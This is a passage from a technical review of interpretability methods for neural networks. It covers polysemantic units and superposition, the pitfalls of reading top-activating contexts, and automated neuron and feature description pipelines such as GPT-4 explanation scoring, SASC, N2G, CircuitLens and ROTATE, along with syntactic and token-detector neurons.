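The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, so there is room for a good deal of learning. The frozen encoder is a cleaner comparison, and it resembles the random directions in BERT. In both cases the network had learned from text, so its activations contained real structure that even arbitrary directions could partly capture. A clear theme may therefore correctly describe part of the model's activation space without showing that the model uses that direction.

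### Several concepts in one unit

The inputs that activate a unit weakly can involve a different concept from those that activate it strongly. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. If Korean text activated this neuron most, its top 20 contexts could all be in Korean, and a reader who saw only those would have no reason to suspect that it also responds to other kinds of text.

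Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, discuss one hypothesised cause, called superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across several neurons. Three concepts can share two units like this:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
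| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart, as far from each other as two dimensions allow. Unit 1 helps to represent all three concepts. Its top contexts all have concept A, a value of −0.5 means that B or C is present, and a value of zero means that none of the three is. An analyst who read only the top contexts would miss B and C and might mistake the unit for a clean detector of A.

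Researchers still disagree about how common such units are. *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* treats the neuron basis as polysemantic, meaning that each activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. Arora and colleagues reply that some neuron-based representations are interpretable.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate mixed concepts, but their features still need to be checked. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested reproduced 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them the most common ones.

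A unit's weaker activations can come from different kinds of input than its strongest ones. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) analysed ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Neuron 136 in its last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels. The paper describes such units as weighted sums of concepts, chosen to predict the whole range of activations.

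Sampling across the activation range would reveal the dogs, but the result depends on how the analyst divides the range. Suppose 1,000 contexts activate a unit, 900 of them below 1 and 100 between 1 and 10. If the analyst splits the contexts into four equal groups by rank, three groups and more than half of the top one lie below 1, so most of the sample comes from weak activations. Splitting the range from 0 to 10 into bands of equal width also gives examples at 3, 5 and 8. Both samples are useful, since the first shows what the unit usually responds to and the second shows how those contexts change as activation gets stronger.

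### High activation and importance

Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether a unit matters most where its activation is high. They set each channel in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each image. They then added up the size of the effects, starting with the images that activated the channel most:

| Share of images, from the top | Share of the channel's total effect |
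|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images have, on average, more than eight times the effect of a typical image. So high activation does indicate importance in this network, if importance is measured per image. But together those 15 images account for only about 0.25 per cent of the channel's influence, so a description that fits only them would leave nearly all of that influence unexplained.

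*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons were a poor guide to which neurons affect behaviour. On most tasks, with numerical expressions the exception, intervening on the neurons that the descriptions picked out had about as much effect as intervening on random ones. Intervening on neurons whose activations correlated best with the relevant tokens had more effect, so the activations contained useful information that the descriptions had lost. No single neuron could change the model's behaviour by itself on any task. A unit that activates strongly may therefore belong to a group that affects behaviour, even if it has little effect alone.

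Some units are most informative when their activation is low. Suppose a unit stays near 0.9 on 95 per cent of tokens and drops to zero inside quotation marks. Its top contexts would be an arbitrary selection of ordinary text, and a reader would probably call the unit uninterpretable. The drop carries 4.3 bits of information because it happens on only one token in 20, while the usual high value carries 0.07 bits. Kádár and colleagues write in their preprint that they sorted activations by "magnitude", which leaves unclear whether strongly negative values could enter their lists.

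When a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, it is positive if both terms are positive and also if both are negative. These can be different situations, so the activation's sign isn't enough to separate them. Separate lists for each combination of the terms' signs would keep them apart.

### Horse racing and legal appeals

An invented unit shows how these problems interact. Suppose it responds to horse racing, with activations spread evenly from 4 to 10, and to legal appeals, with activations from 3 to 9. On everything else it stays below 2. A sports corpus contains 1,200 contexts about racing and 12 about appeals, and a mixed corpus contains 60 about racing and 1,200 about appeals. The last row changes one detail, by making the unit's response to appeals weaker:

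| Corpus | Activation on appeals | Top 20 contexts | 20 random contexts with activation above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 3 to 9 | 20 racing | most likely 20 racing |
| Mixed | 3 to 9 | about 10 racing, 10 appeals | about 1 racing, 19 appeals |
| Mixed | 3 to 7 | 20 racing | about 1 racing, 19 appeals |

Sampling weaker activations would probably not help on the sports corpus. Only 1 per cent of the active contexts are about appeals, so a random sample of 20 has an 18 per cent chance of including one. The analyst needs different text. When the unit responds more weakly to appeals, a varied corpus isn't enough, because appeals are the topic of 95 per cent of the contexts that activate the unit but are missing from the top 20. The analyst also has to look at contexts below the top 20.

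"Horse racing" is still an accurate description of how the unit behaves on sports text, but it is a mistake to leave out "on sports text". Bolukbasi and colleagues call such a concept dataset-level, meaning that a direction follows it only within the region of the space that a particular dataset occupies.

Suppose the analyst now knows that the unit responds to both horse racing and legal appeals. The unit might be polysemantic, or it might respond to one broader concept, such as a result that officials can overturn, which would cover both a stewards' inquiry and a court of appeal. The analyst can't use a jockey's appeal against a ban to tell which explanation is right, because either topic would activate the unit. (The 12 appeals in the sports corpus are probably of this kind, and an analyst might well count them as racing.) Better tests separate the broader concept from both topics. If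 the unit's activation stays below 2 when a cricket umpire reverses a decision or an exam board changes a mark, but the unit responds to a description of horses leaving the starting gate, then it responds to two separate concepts.

### Checks for each premise

Each failure calls for its own check:

| What may be wrong | Check |
|---|---|
| Readers see a theme that isn't there | mix in lists of random contexts, hide which are which, and have two people judge each list |
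| The theme comes from a few unusual sentences | count how many other units have the same sentences in their lists |
| Any direction would have such a theme | read the top contexts of random directions in the same layer |
| The network didn't learn the concept | repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights |
| The corpus is too narrow | make a separate top list for each of several corpora |
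| Weaker activations follow another concept | sample contexts by rank and by equal bands of activation, including values below zero |
| High activation has little effect on the output | ablate the unit on contexts from each band and compare the effects |

Most of these checks take little compute. Four lists of 32 contexts for each neuron in the Llama collection would hold about 59 million entries, and the program could fill them in a single pass. Ablation takes much more compute. Testing every neuron in that model on only 20 contexts would require over nine million additional runs, so ablation is best reserved for units whose names have already passed the other checks.

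## Turning top contexts into tested descriptions

GPT-2 XL, a language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP layers. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read the top contexts and name every neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons instead. They also turned each description into predictions they could check, whereas Kádár and colleagues had judged for themselves whether a theme fitted.

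### Explain, simulate, compare

The procedure uses three models. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, contains the neurons. The explainer, GPT-4, reads some of a neuron's top excerpts with the activation at each token and writes a short description. The simulator, also GPT-4, is given only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The description's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

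Here is how two descriptions of the invented possessive-pronoun unit would score on one caption:

| | a | girl | brushing | her | hair | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
| Predicted from "possessive pronouns" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Predicted from "words about women" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.39 |

Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that the predictions go up to 10 and the activations only to 0.9.

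*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the explainer receives five top excerpts of 64 tokens each. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), instead give the top 20 of 50,000 texts. The five may have come from those 20.

The choice of excerpts used to test a description matters as much as the choice of excerpts shown to the explainer. Most neurons are rarely active, so five random excerpts may contain no strong activation, which leaves the correlation mostly noise. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which adds five top excerpts to the five random ones. This score is less noisy, but it favours descriptions that fit only the neuron's strongest responses.

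They had a more direct test too, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how far the model's predictions move:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\, m(x)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu),\, m(x)\big)}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ the simulated activations, $\mu$ the neuron's mean activation, and JSD the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions. If substituting the simulated activations changes the output by a JSD of 0.02 and substituting the mean changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

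OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower when the subject model was larger. Human descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's, but GPT-4's improved when it was asked to generate counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

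Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to correlate better with those predictions, and repeated. In layer 10 this raised the average score to 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of neurons. But the procedure fits the direction to the description, so the score doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

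All of these figures date from 2023, and stronger models now write the descriptions. However good the explainer, though, OpenAI's announcement notes that a description of the text that activates a neuron doesn't show what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model for a capital letter or might count sentences, and the same description would fit both.

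### High scores, many errors

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of these descriptions, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with the best scores (0.8 or higher). For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. A second set of sentences came from searching a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the activating words fitted the description.

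Of the sentences that fitted a description, 64 per cent activated the neuron. Of the sentences that activated the neuron, 50 per cent fitted the description. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the names in the earlier pronoun example.) The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. These are some of the errors:

| Description | Activates the neuron, as predicted | Fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron |
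|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
| four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" |
| reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" |

The 50 per cent figure is a little unfair to the descriptions. The test counts any activation above zero, but the descriptions came from top excerpts, so some of the misses are probably weak responses that nobody had tried to describe. That doesn't explain why more than a third of the sentences that fitted a description produced no activation above zero.

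A high correlation is compatible with this because the score rests on only ten excerpts. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so they can't expose the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

so the description will nearly always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong. Correlation did best of the six measures compared earlier from Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, so the weakness here lies in the sample of text rather than in the measure.

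Among the 300 descriptions, the correlation between their original scores and their F1 scores was −0.1. This is only limited evidence against the original scores, because they all fell between 0.8 and 1, leaving little variation to correlate with the F1 scores.

The same paper's causal test uses prompts that the model always completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt but gives the neurons under study the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones. Single neurons may be too small a unit for this test. In the first layer, producing 80 per cent of the effect took the 20 per cent of neurons that correlated best with the relevant tokens.

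### Token patterns instead of sentences

Part of the difficulty is that natural-language descriptions can be ambiguous. For example, "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves it unclear whether 1995 should activate the neuron. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* therefore suggests writing descriptions in a formal language, such as a programming language.

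Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, had already tried something similar. Their program, Neuron to Graph, turns a neuron's top excerpts into a graph of token patterns in four steps:

1. It cuts each excerpt down to the token with the highest activation, then restores earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is back to at least half its original value.
2. It masks each remaining token in turn. If masking "don't" lowers the activation at "stop" from 8 to 1, the importance of "don't" is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.
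3. It replaces each important token with likely alternatives from BERT and runs the new texts through the model. This can show, for instance, that "won't" works as well as "don't".
4. It stores the results as a tree that starts at the activating token and runs backwards through the context, with wildcards for tokens whose importance is below 0.75.

For any new text, a program can predict the activation by looking for a matching path in the tree and returning the stored value, without a language model to interpret the wording. The second and third steps also test experimentally which words cause the activation, whereas a reader of top contexts can only guess.

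Foote and colleagues tested 50 random neurons from each layer of a six-layer model. They split each neuron's top 20 excerpts in half, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten, counting a token as active if its activation was more than half of the neuron's maximum:

| Layer | Share of predicted activations that were real | Share of real activations predicted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
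| 0 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Neurons in early layers mostly respond to a few tokens in simple contexts, which a graph can describe well. But one neuron in layer 3 responds to text about software licensing, and a list of exact tokens can only cover such a topic piece by piece. Both halves of the data also come from the top 20 excerpts, so even the score of 0.74 doesn't measure how well the description fits weaker activations.

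### Writing new text to test a summary

In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) kept descriptions in ordinary English but tested them on text outside the corpus. Their method, SASC ("Summarize and Score"), first ranks the three-word sequences in a corpus by how strongly they activate a unit, much as Kádár and colleagues did. GPT-3 then generates five candidate descriptions from a random 30 of the top 50 sequences.

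SASC has GPT-3 write ten sentences that fit each candidate description and ten that don't. The candidate's score is the unit's mean activation on the sentences that fit minus its mean activation on those that don't, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the corpus. If the means are 5 and 2 and the standard deviation is 2, the score is 1.5. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

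Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial ones. Each responds to text in proportion to its similarity to a key phrase, such as "sports", as measured by a separate model. They then judged by hand how often the method recovered the phrase:

| Setting | SASC | Summary of the top sequences, without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus on the unit's own topic | 88% | 75% |
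| Corpus chosen at random from the 54 topics | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the activations | 68% | 46% |

Testing the candidates therefore helps in every setting. Inputs built by gradient ascent, as Poerner and colleagues did, led to the right phrase in only 9 per cent of cases, further evidence that higher activation doesn't make an input easier to interpret. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that SASC's own figures are inflated, because its corpora came from the collection used to define the units. The drop from 88 to 67 per cent gives some idea of how much the results depend on having relevant text.

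Singh and colleagues also compared SASC's descriptions with human descriptions of directions that other researchers had learned from BERT's activations. SASC's description scored higher in 61 per cent of cases, and the average score was 1.6 standard deviations for SASC and 1.0 for the human descriptions. The comparison favours SASC because it had used the same score to choose each description from five candidates, while the human descriptions had not been selected this way.

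### Sparse autoencoder features

Those directions in BERT were forerunners of sparse autoencoder features, which are now the units researchers usually describe automatically. If a neuron responds to citations, Korean text and HTTP requests, no short description will fit it, however good the explainer is. Sparse autoencoders are meant to give each concept its own feature. Their features are also zero on almost all text, so a description of when a feature is active covers most of what there is to know about it.

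*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore treats a description as a yes-or-no classifier. It introduces five scores that are cheaper than simulation, including these two:

- In detection, a language model reads the description and a whole excerpt, and decides whether the excerpt activates the feature.
- In fuzzing, the excerpt has some tokens marked, and the language model decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

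Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. If the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" were described as just "the word 'stop'", the description would do well on fuzzing, since the correct marks are on "stop". It would do worse on detection if the test included sentences about bus stops.

EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. As an example of typical scores, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

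As with average precision, activating text is far more common in these tests than in a corpus, so the accuracies don't measure how often ordinary text that fits the description activates the feature.

A scoring model may also use clues unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes a control for this, in which a model learns to predict activations with the description left blank, so any accuracy it reaches must come from the excerpts.

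Descriptions still depend on the corpus when analysts switch to features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, one feature of a small Pythia model gets a description about biological pathogens from general text and one about computer viruses from code, while its simulation scores stay fairly stable. An analyst who had only one of these descriptions could not tell from the score that the other exists.

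Some features have no top contexts to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that 15 per cent of the features in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens of web text. On text closer to the training data, only 1 per cent never did. A good score also doesn't prove that the subject model learned the concept, as the experiments with random networks showed.

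### What a unit does to the output

The same paper describes a feature that makes Gemma produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, looked for ways to describe that side of a unit. They compared three kinds of evidence for the explainer:

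- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the unit most, as in the earlier pipelines.
- VocabProj uses no text. A language model has an unembedding matrix, which converts its final internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the unit's own direction by this matrix shows which tokens it promotes and which it suppresses.
- TokenChange sets the unit to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most.

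Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's mean activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text generated by the studied model, one with this unit amplified and two with other units amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

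MaxAct did better on the input test and the other two methods did better on the output test, with the largest gaps reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Giving the explainer several kinds of evidence at once usually worked best. For Gemma-2, these combinations scored 6 to 10 per cent higher than the best single method on both tests. For example, one feature is active mostly on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these two facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

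The input test is easy to pass. Any difference between the two means is enough, so a worthless description would pass about half the time. A pass therefore shows that a description is roughly right, but not that it is as precise as it sounds.

### Several concepts in one description

A one-sentence description can still fit a feature poorly, because features can be polysemantic too. The PRISM framework (2025) addresses this by allowing a feature to have several concepts. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites PRISM and proposes its own solution, CircuitLens, which groups a feature's activating texts by what caused the activation rather than by topic.

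One method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Transcoders make it possible to calculate how much each earlier feature or attention head contributed to an activation. The method groups texts that share many of these contributors, then a language model describes each group and merges the descriptions.

In Gemma-2-2B, features had an average of 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. Golimblevskaia and colleagues interpret the layer 7 average as clear polysemanticity, but some groups may be different routes to a single concept. They suspect that the method picks up parts of circuits as well as whole ones.

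Tracing the causes of an activation can also reveal a pattern that is not obvious from the activating words. The top texts for one feature in layer 12 seemed to have little in common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues masked everything that had not contributed to the activation and found that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as known, with words such as "this" or "the former".

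CircuitLens still needs a corpus. It samples 100 texts from across the activation range rather than only the top ones, giving extra weight to the rare texts that activate the unit strongly. It did even better when Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied it to top texts from 2.3 billion tokens instead of a sample from 24 million, so sampling across the range did not make up for the smaller corpus.

### Descriptions from weights

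The companion method, WeightLens, doesn't use a corpus. It multiplies a feature's input weights by the embedding matrix to find tokens that should activate the feature, and adds tokens from the descriptions of earlier features strongly connected to it. It then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. These tokens are the description, so WeightLens doesn't need an explainer model either.

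WeightLens, which describes features from the model's weights alone, works for features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. It found at least one valid token for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma and 25.4 per cent in Llama. For those features, its descriptions were about as good as ones from top contexts at producing text that activates the feature. Descriptions from top contexts did better on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on text that doesn't fit the description. A feature that activates on "stop" by itself may be more selective in a sentence, and this can't be seen from the weights alone.

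The features without a valid token also had worse descriptions from top contexts. The two methods therefore tend to fail on the same features, so WeightLens is more useful for checking easy features with little compute than for describing hard ones.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, returned to ordinary neurons and tried to split each one into its separate concepts. Their method, ROTATE, relies on kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. If a direction gives one token in 100 a score of 1 and the rest 0, the kurtosis of those scores is about 98, compared with 1 if half the tokens score 1. Directions that promote a small set of related tokens therefore have high kurtosis.

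ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and looks for a nearby vector $\mathbf{v}$ whose token scores $\mathbf{z}$ have high kurtosis, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{z})\big) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v})$$

The first term rewards a vector for concentrating on a few tokens, and the rest penalises it for moving away from the neuron. After finding one such vector, called a channel, the program masks the channel's main tokens and searches again, 50 times in all.

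Removing a channel from the neuron's input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched the channel and left it almost unchanged on others. This is good evidence that the channels separate things the neuron responds to. In a second test, a judge saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five. The judge was right 49 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 to 49 per cent when sparse autoencoder features replaced channels and 20 per cent for guessing.

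ROTATE, which Avrahamy and colleagues call data-free, finds channels without using data but uses a corpus to describe them. The language model that writes the descriptions receives each channel's top tokens and its top activating examples from 2 million tokens of text. The judge's test also used texts from the neuron's top 1,000, which is the top 0.05 per cent of that corpus.

They then merged the channel descriptions into one description per neuron and compared it with that of Choi and colleagues, who use simulation to select the best of several candidates. On texts ranked from 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred ROTATE's description in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. Compared with descriptions based on top texts and promoted tokens, ROTATE's did about equally well on the strongest texts and clearly better on the weaker ones. This fits the earlier finding that descriptions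 from top contexts get worse as activation falls, although even the 500th text activates a neuron far above its typical level.

### Labelling whole computations

Descriptions are now also used in larger analyses, such as attribution graphs, which show which features or neurons contributed to one prediction and how they influenced each other. To make a graph readable, a researcher groups related nodes into "supernodes", which can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automated this for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five activating texts and the tokens it promotes and suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. Annotating a graph this way costs between 5 and 60 cents.

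They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model saw the description of a supernode and had to find its member among ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated a member:

| Grouping | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
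| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours the automatic groups, because the program formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. People may group features for reasons that the descriptions leave out, such as where the features sit in the graph. On the second test, which is fairer, the two kinds of grouping are practically equal.

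Patel and colleagues also used 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Texas in order to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The program found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing that supernode made the correct answer less likely and amplifying it made it more likely, so in this case labels that came largely from top contexts identified something the model uses. On arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found.

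## What corpus analysis has shown about linguistic knowledge

The best-supported findings about language from corpus analysis are about single words. Showing that a unit responds to grammar is much harder, because words and grammatical roles regularly occur together. For example, "a" is nearly always a determiner, so a unit that detects the word "a" also looks like a determiner detector.

### Words and word parts

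Na and colleagues sorted the concepts found in their convolutional networks by size, from morphemes to five-word phrases, and counted the units aligned with each size in every layer. The earliest layers had more units aligned with morphemes and single words, and later layers had more aligned with phrases. The networks' design makes this almost inevitable, since a unit in the first layer receives only a few characters at a time.

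In the translation networks, the mix of concept sizes changed a lot over the first five layers and then hardly at all up to the fifteenth. Na and colleagues suspected that the encoder had more layers than it needed, so they retrained the model with encoders of different depths. Going beyond six layers barely changed translation quality, but using fewer than four lowered it significantly. The mix of concept sizes therefore settled at about the depth where extra layers stopped improving translation.

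Some units grouped words with a similar role or meaning. One unit in the last layer of a translation network was activated by "what", "who" and "where", and another by "sure", "know" and "aware". A unit in the first layer of a classification network was activated by "1999", "1969" and "1992". The input to these networks is characters, so the year unit may simply detect "19", and the question words all contain "wh". "Sure", "know" and "aware" share no such spelling, which makes that unit better evidence of a shared meaning.

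A few concepts had many units and most had few or none. In the last layer of a network that sorts news articles by topic, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.73 with the concept's frequency in the training text. Its correlation with the concept's effect on the network's loss (its training error) was 0.49. To measure this effect, Na and colleagues replaced the concept with meaningless characters and averaged the change in loss over all sentences. (As printed, their formula gives important concepts a negative score, which is presumably a misprint.)

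They conclude that networks learn to identify concepts that are frequent or important for the task. This is plausible, but both correlations partly follow from the method. A concept becomes a candidate only if it occurs in a unit's top ten sentences, and frequent words have more chances to occur there. The effect on the loss also depends on frequency, because sentences without the concept contribute zero to the average. A concept that changes the loss by 0.2 in a tenth of sentences scores 0.02, while one that changes it by 1 in a hundredth of sentences scores 0.01.

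### Neurons for single tokens

There is stronger evidence for word detectors in transformers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the MLP neurons of OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons output exactly zero unless their input is positive, so there is no need to choose a threshold for "active". A neuron counts as a token detector if it passes three steps:

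1. Five or fewer tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its activations.
2. From these, the analyst keeps only the tokens that activate it at least 95 per cent of the time they occur.
3. The remaining tokens still account for at least 95 per cent of its activations.

The second step sets a minimum for recall, and the third sets a minimum for precision. Both steps cover every activation in more than 5 million tokens of text, not only the strongest ones.

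The largest model has 5,351 token detectors in the first half of its layers. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". One responds to "he", "him" and "himself", so it groups words by more than spelling. Token detectors are a small minority, since a single layer of this model has more than 35,000 neurons. In some early layers, over 70 per cent of neurons never activated on 20 million tokens. Those neurons may have no function, or they may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

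Different layers mostly detect different tokens. No layer of the largest model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. An analyst who searched one layer for a "weather" neuron and found none could easily find one in another layer.

Voita and colleagues also multiplied the detectors' output weights by the vocabulary matrix to see which tokens they promote and suppress. The "school" detector promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school" itself. Over 80 per cent of token detectors push the model's internal vector away from the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as a mechanism for removing information about the current word. It may also just be that a word like "school" rarely follows itself, so lowering its score improves the prediction. They inferred the effect from the weights and didn't ablate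 the neurons. Ablation could have helped decide between these explanations.

### Neurons for position

Some OPT neurons respond to a token's position regardless of the text. Voita and colleagues found them by calculating the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted slightly from the next, so that together they cover all 2,048 positions. The passages that activate such a neuron most strongly would be unrelated, so a reader would probably call the neuron uninterpretable.

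The larger models don't have these oscillating neurons. They rely on coarser ones, such as those active only before or only after a certain position. Voita and colleagues think that larger models depend less on absolute position.

They also looked at when the oscillating neurons appear in a 125-million-parameter model that they trained themselves. Strong position neurons were present after 50,000 training batches, but oscillating ones were absent at 150,000 and present at 300,000. The result covers one small model at three points in training and concerns position rather than grammar, so it doesn't establish when grammatical units emerge. It does show that a search early in training can miss a type of unit that develops later.

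### A test for syntactic units

A syntactic unit should respond to a construction across different words, and should not respond to the same words without the construction. Suppose a unit's top contexts include "going to leave" and "going to win". The analyst could compare its activation at the last word of four phrases:

| | "to" introduces a verb | "to" introduces a place |
|---|---|---|
| With "going" | going to leave | going to London |
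| With another word | hoping to win | a train to Paris |

A unit for infinitives should activate strongly in the left column and weakly in the right, while a unit for the phrase "going to" should activate strongly in the top row and weakly in the bottom. The top contexts for the "going to" unit could still all contain infinitives if "going to" rarely came before a place in the corpus.

The same idea works as a score over a whole corpus. Let $A$ be the bin of the unit's activation, $D$ the grammatical label and $W$ the word. The conditional mutual information

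$$I(A; D \mid W) = \sum_w p(w) \sum_{a,d} p(a,d \mid w) \log \frac{p(a,d \mid w)}{p(a \mid w)\,p(d \mid w)}$$

measures how much the activation reveals about the label once the word is known. A unit that is active on every "a" and nowhere else shares a lot of ordinary mutual information with the determiner label. Its conditional score is zero, because its activation doesn't vary among occurrences of the same word. The score still misses the influence of neighbouring words, so it complements the four phrases but doesn't replace them.

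A left-to-right network can't make distinctions that depend on later words. For example, the parser gives "dog" different labels in "the black dog" and "the black dog is running", but every unit has the same activation at "dog" in both because the network has read the same three words. When a unit matches a dependency label imperfectly, the reason may therefore be that the network hasn't yet read the words that determine the label.

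### The dependency-trigram units

Kádár and colleagues chose one example unit per network for its high mutual information with sequences of three dependency labels. If these units followed a single sequence, their top contexts should share it:

| Unit | Dependency trigrams of the five top contexts |
|---|---|
| LM, 511 | pobj–acl–prep (twice), pobj–pcomp–prep, cc–conj–prep, pobj–acl–advmod |
| TEXTUAL, 735 | root–prep–det (three times), nsubj–root–det, root–acl–det |
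| VISUAL, 875 | root–acl–det (twice), aux–conj–det, det–pobj–advmod, nummod–nsubj–aux |

TEXTUAL's unit comes closest, with three matching trigrams out of five. But those three are "male on a", "man on a" and "person on a", which differ only in the word for a person, and the other two contexts also have a person followed by "a". A unit that detects a word for a person shortly before "a" would produce the same list. To test this, an analyst could try "bench on a", which keeps the construction without the person, and "beside the man a", which keeps "man" and "a" but not the construction.

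Kádár and colleagues see an animate subject or root in these contexts. This pattern partly depends on meaning, since "bench on a" and "man on a" have the same dependency labels but only the man is animate. The LM unit that responds to "people preparing" and "gets ready" is a clearer example of sensitivity to meaning, because the two phrases differ in construction but have similar meanings.

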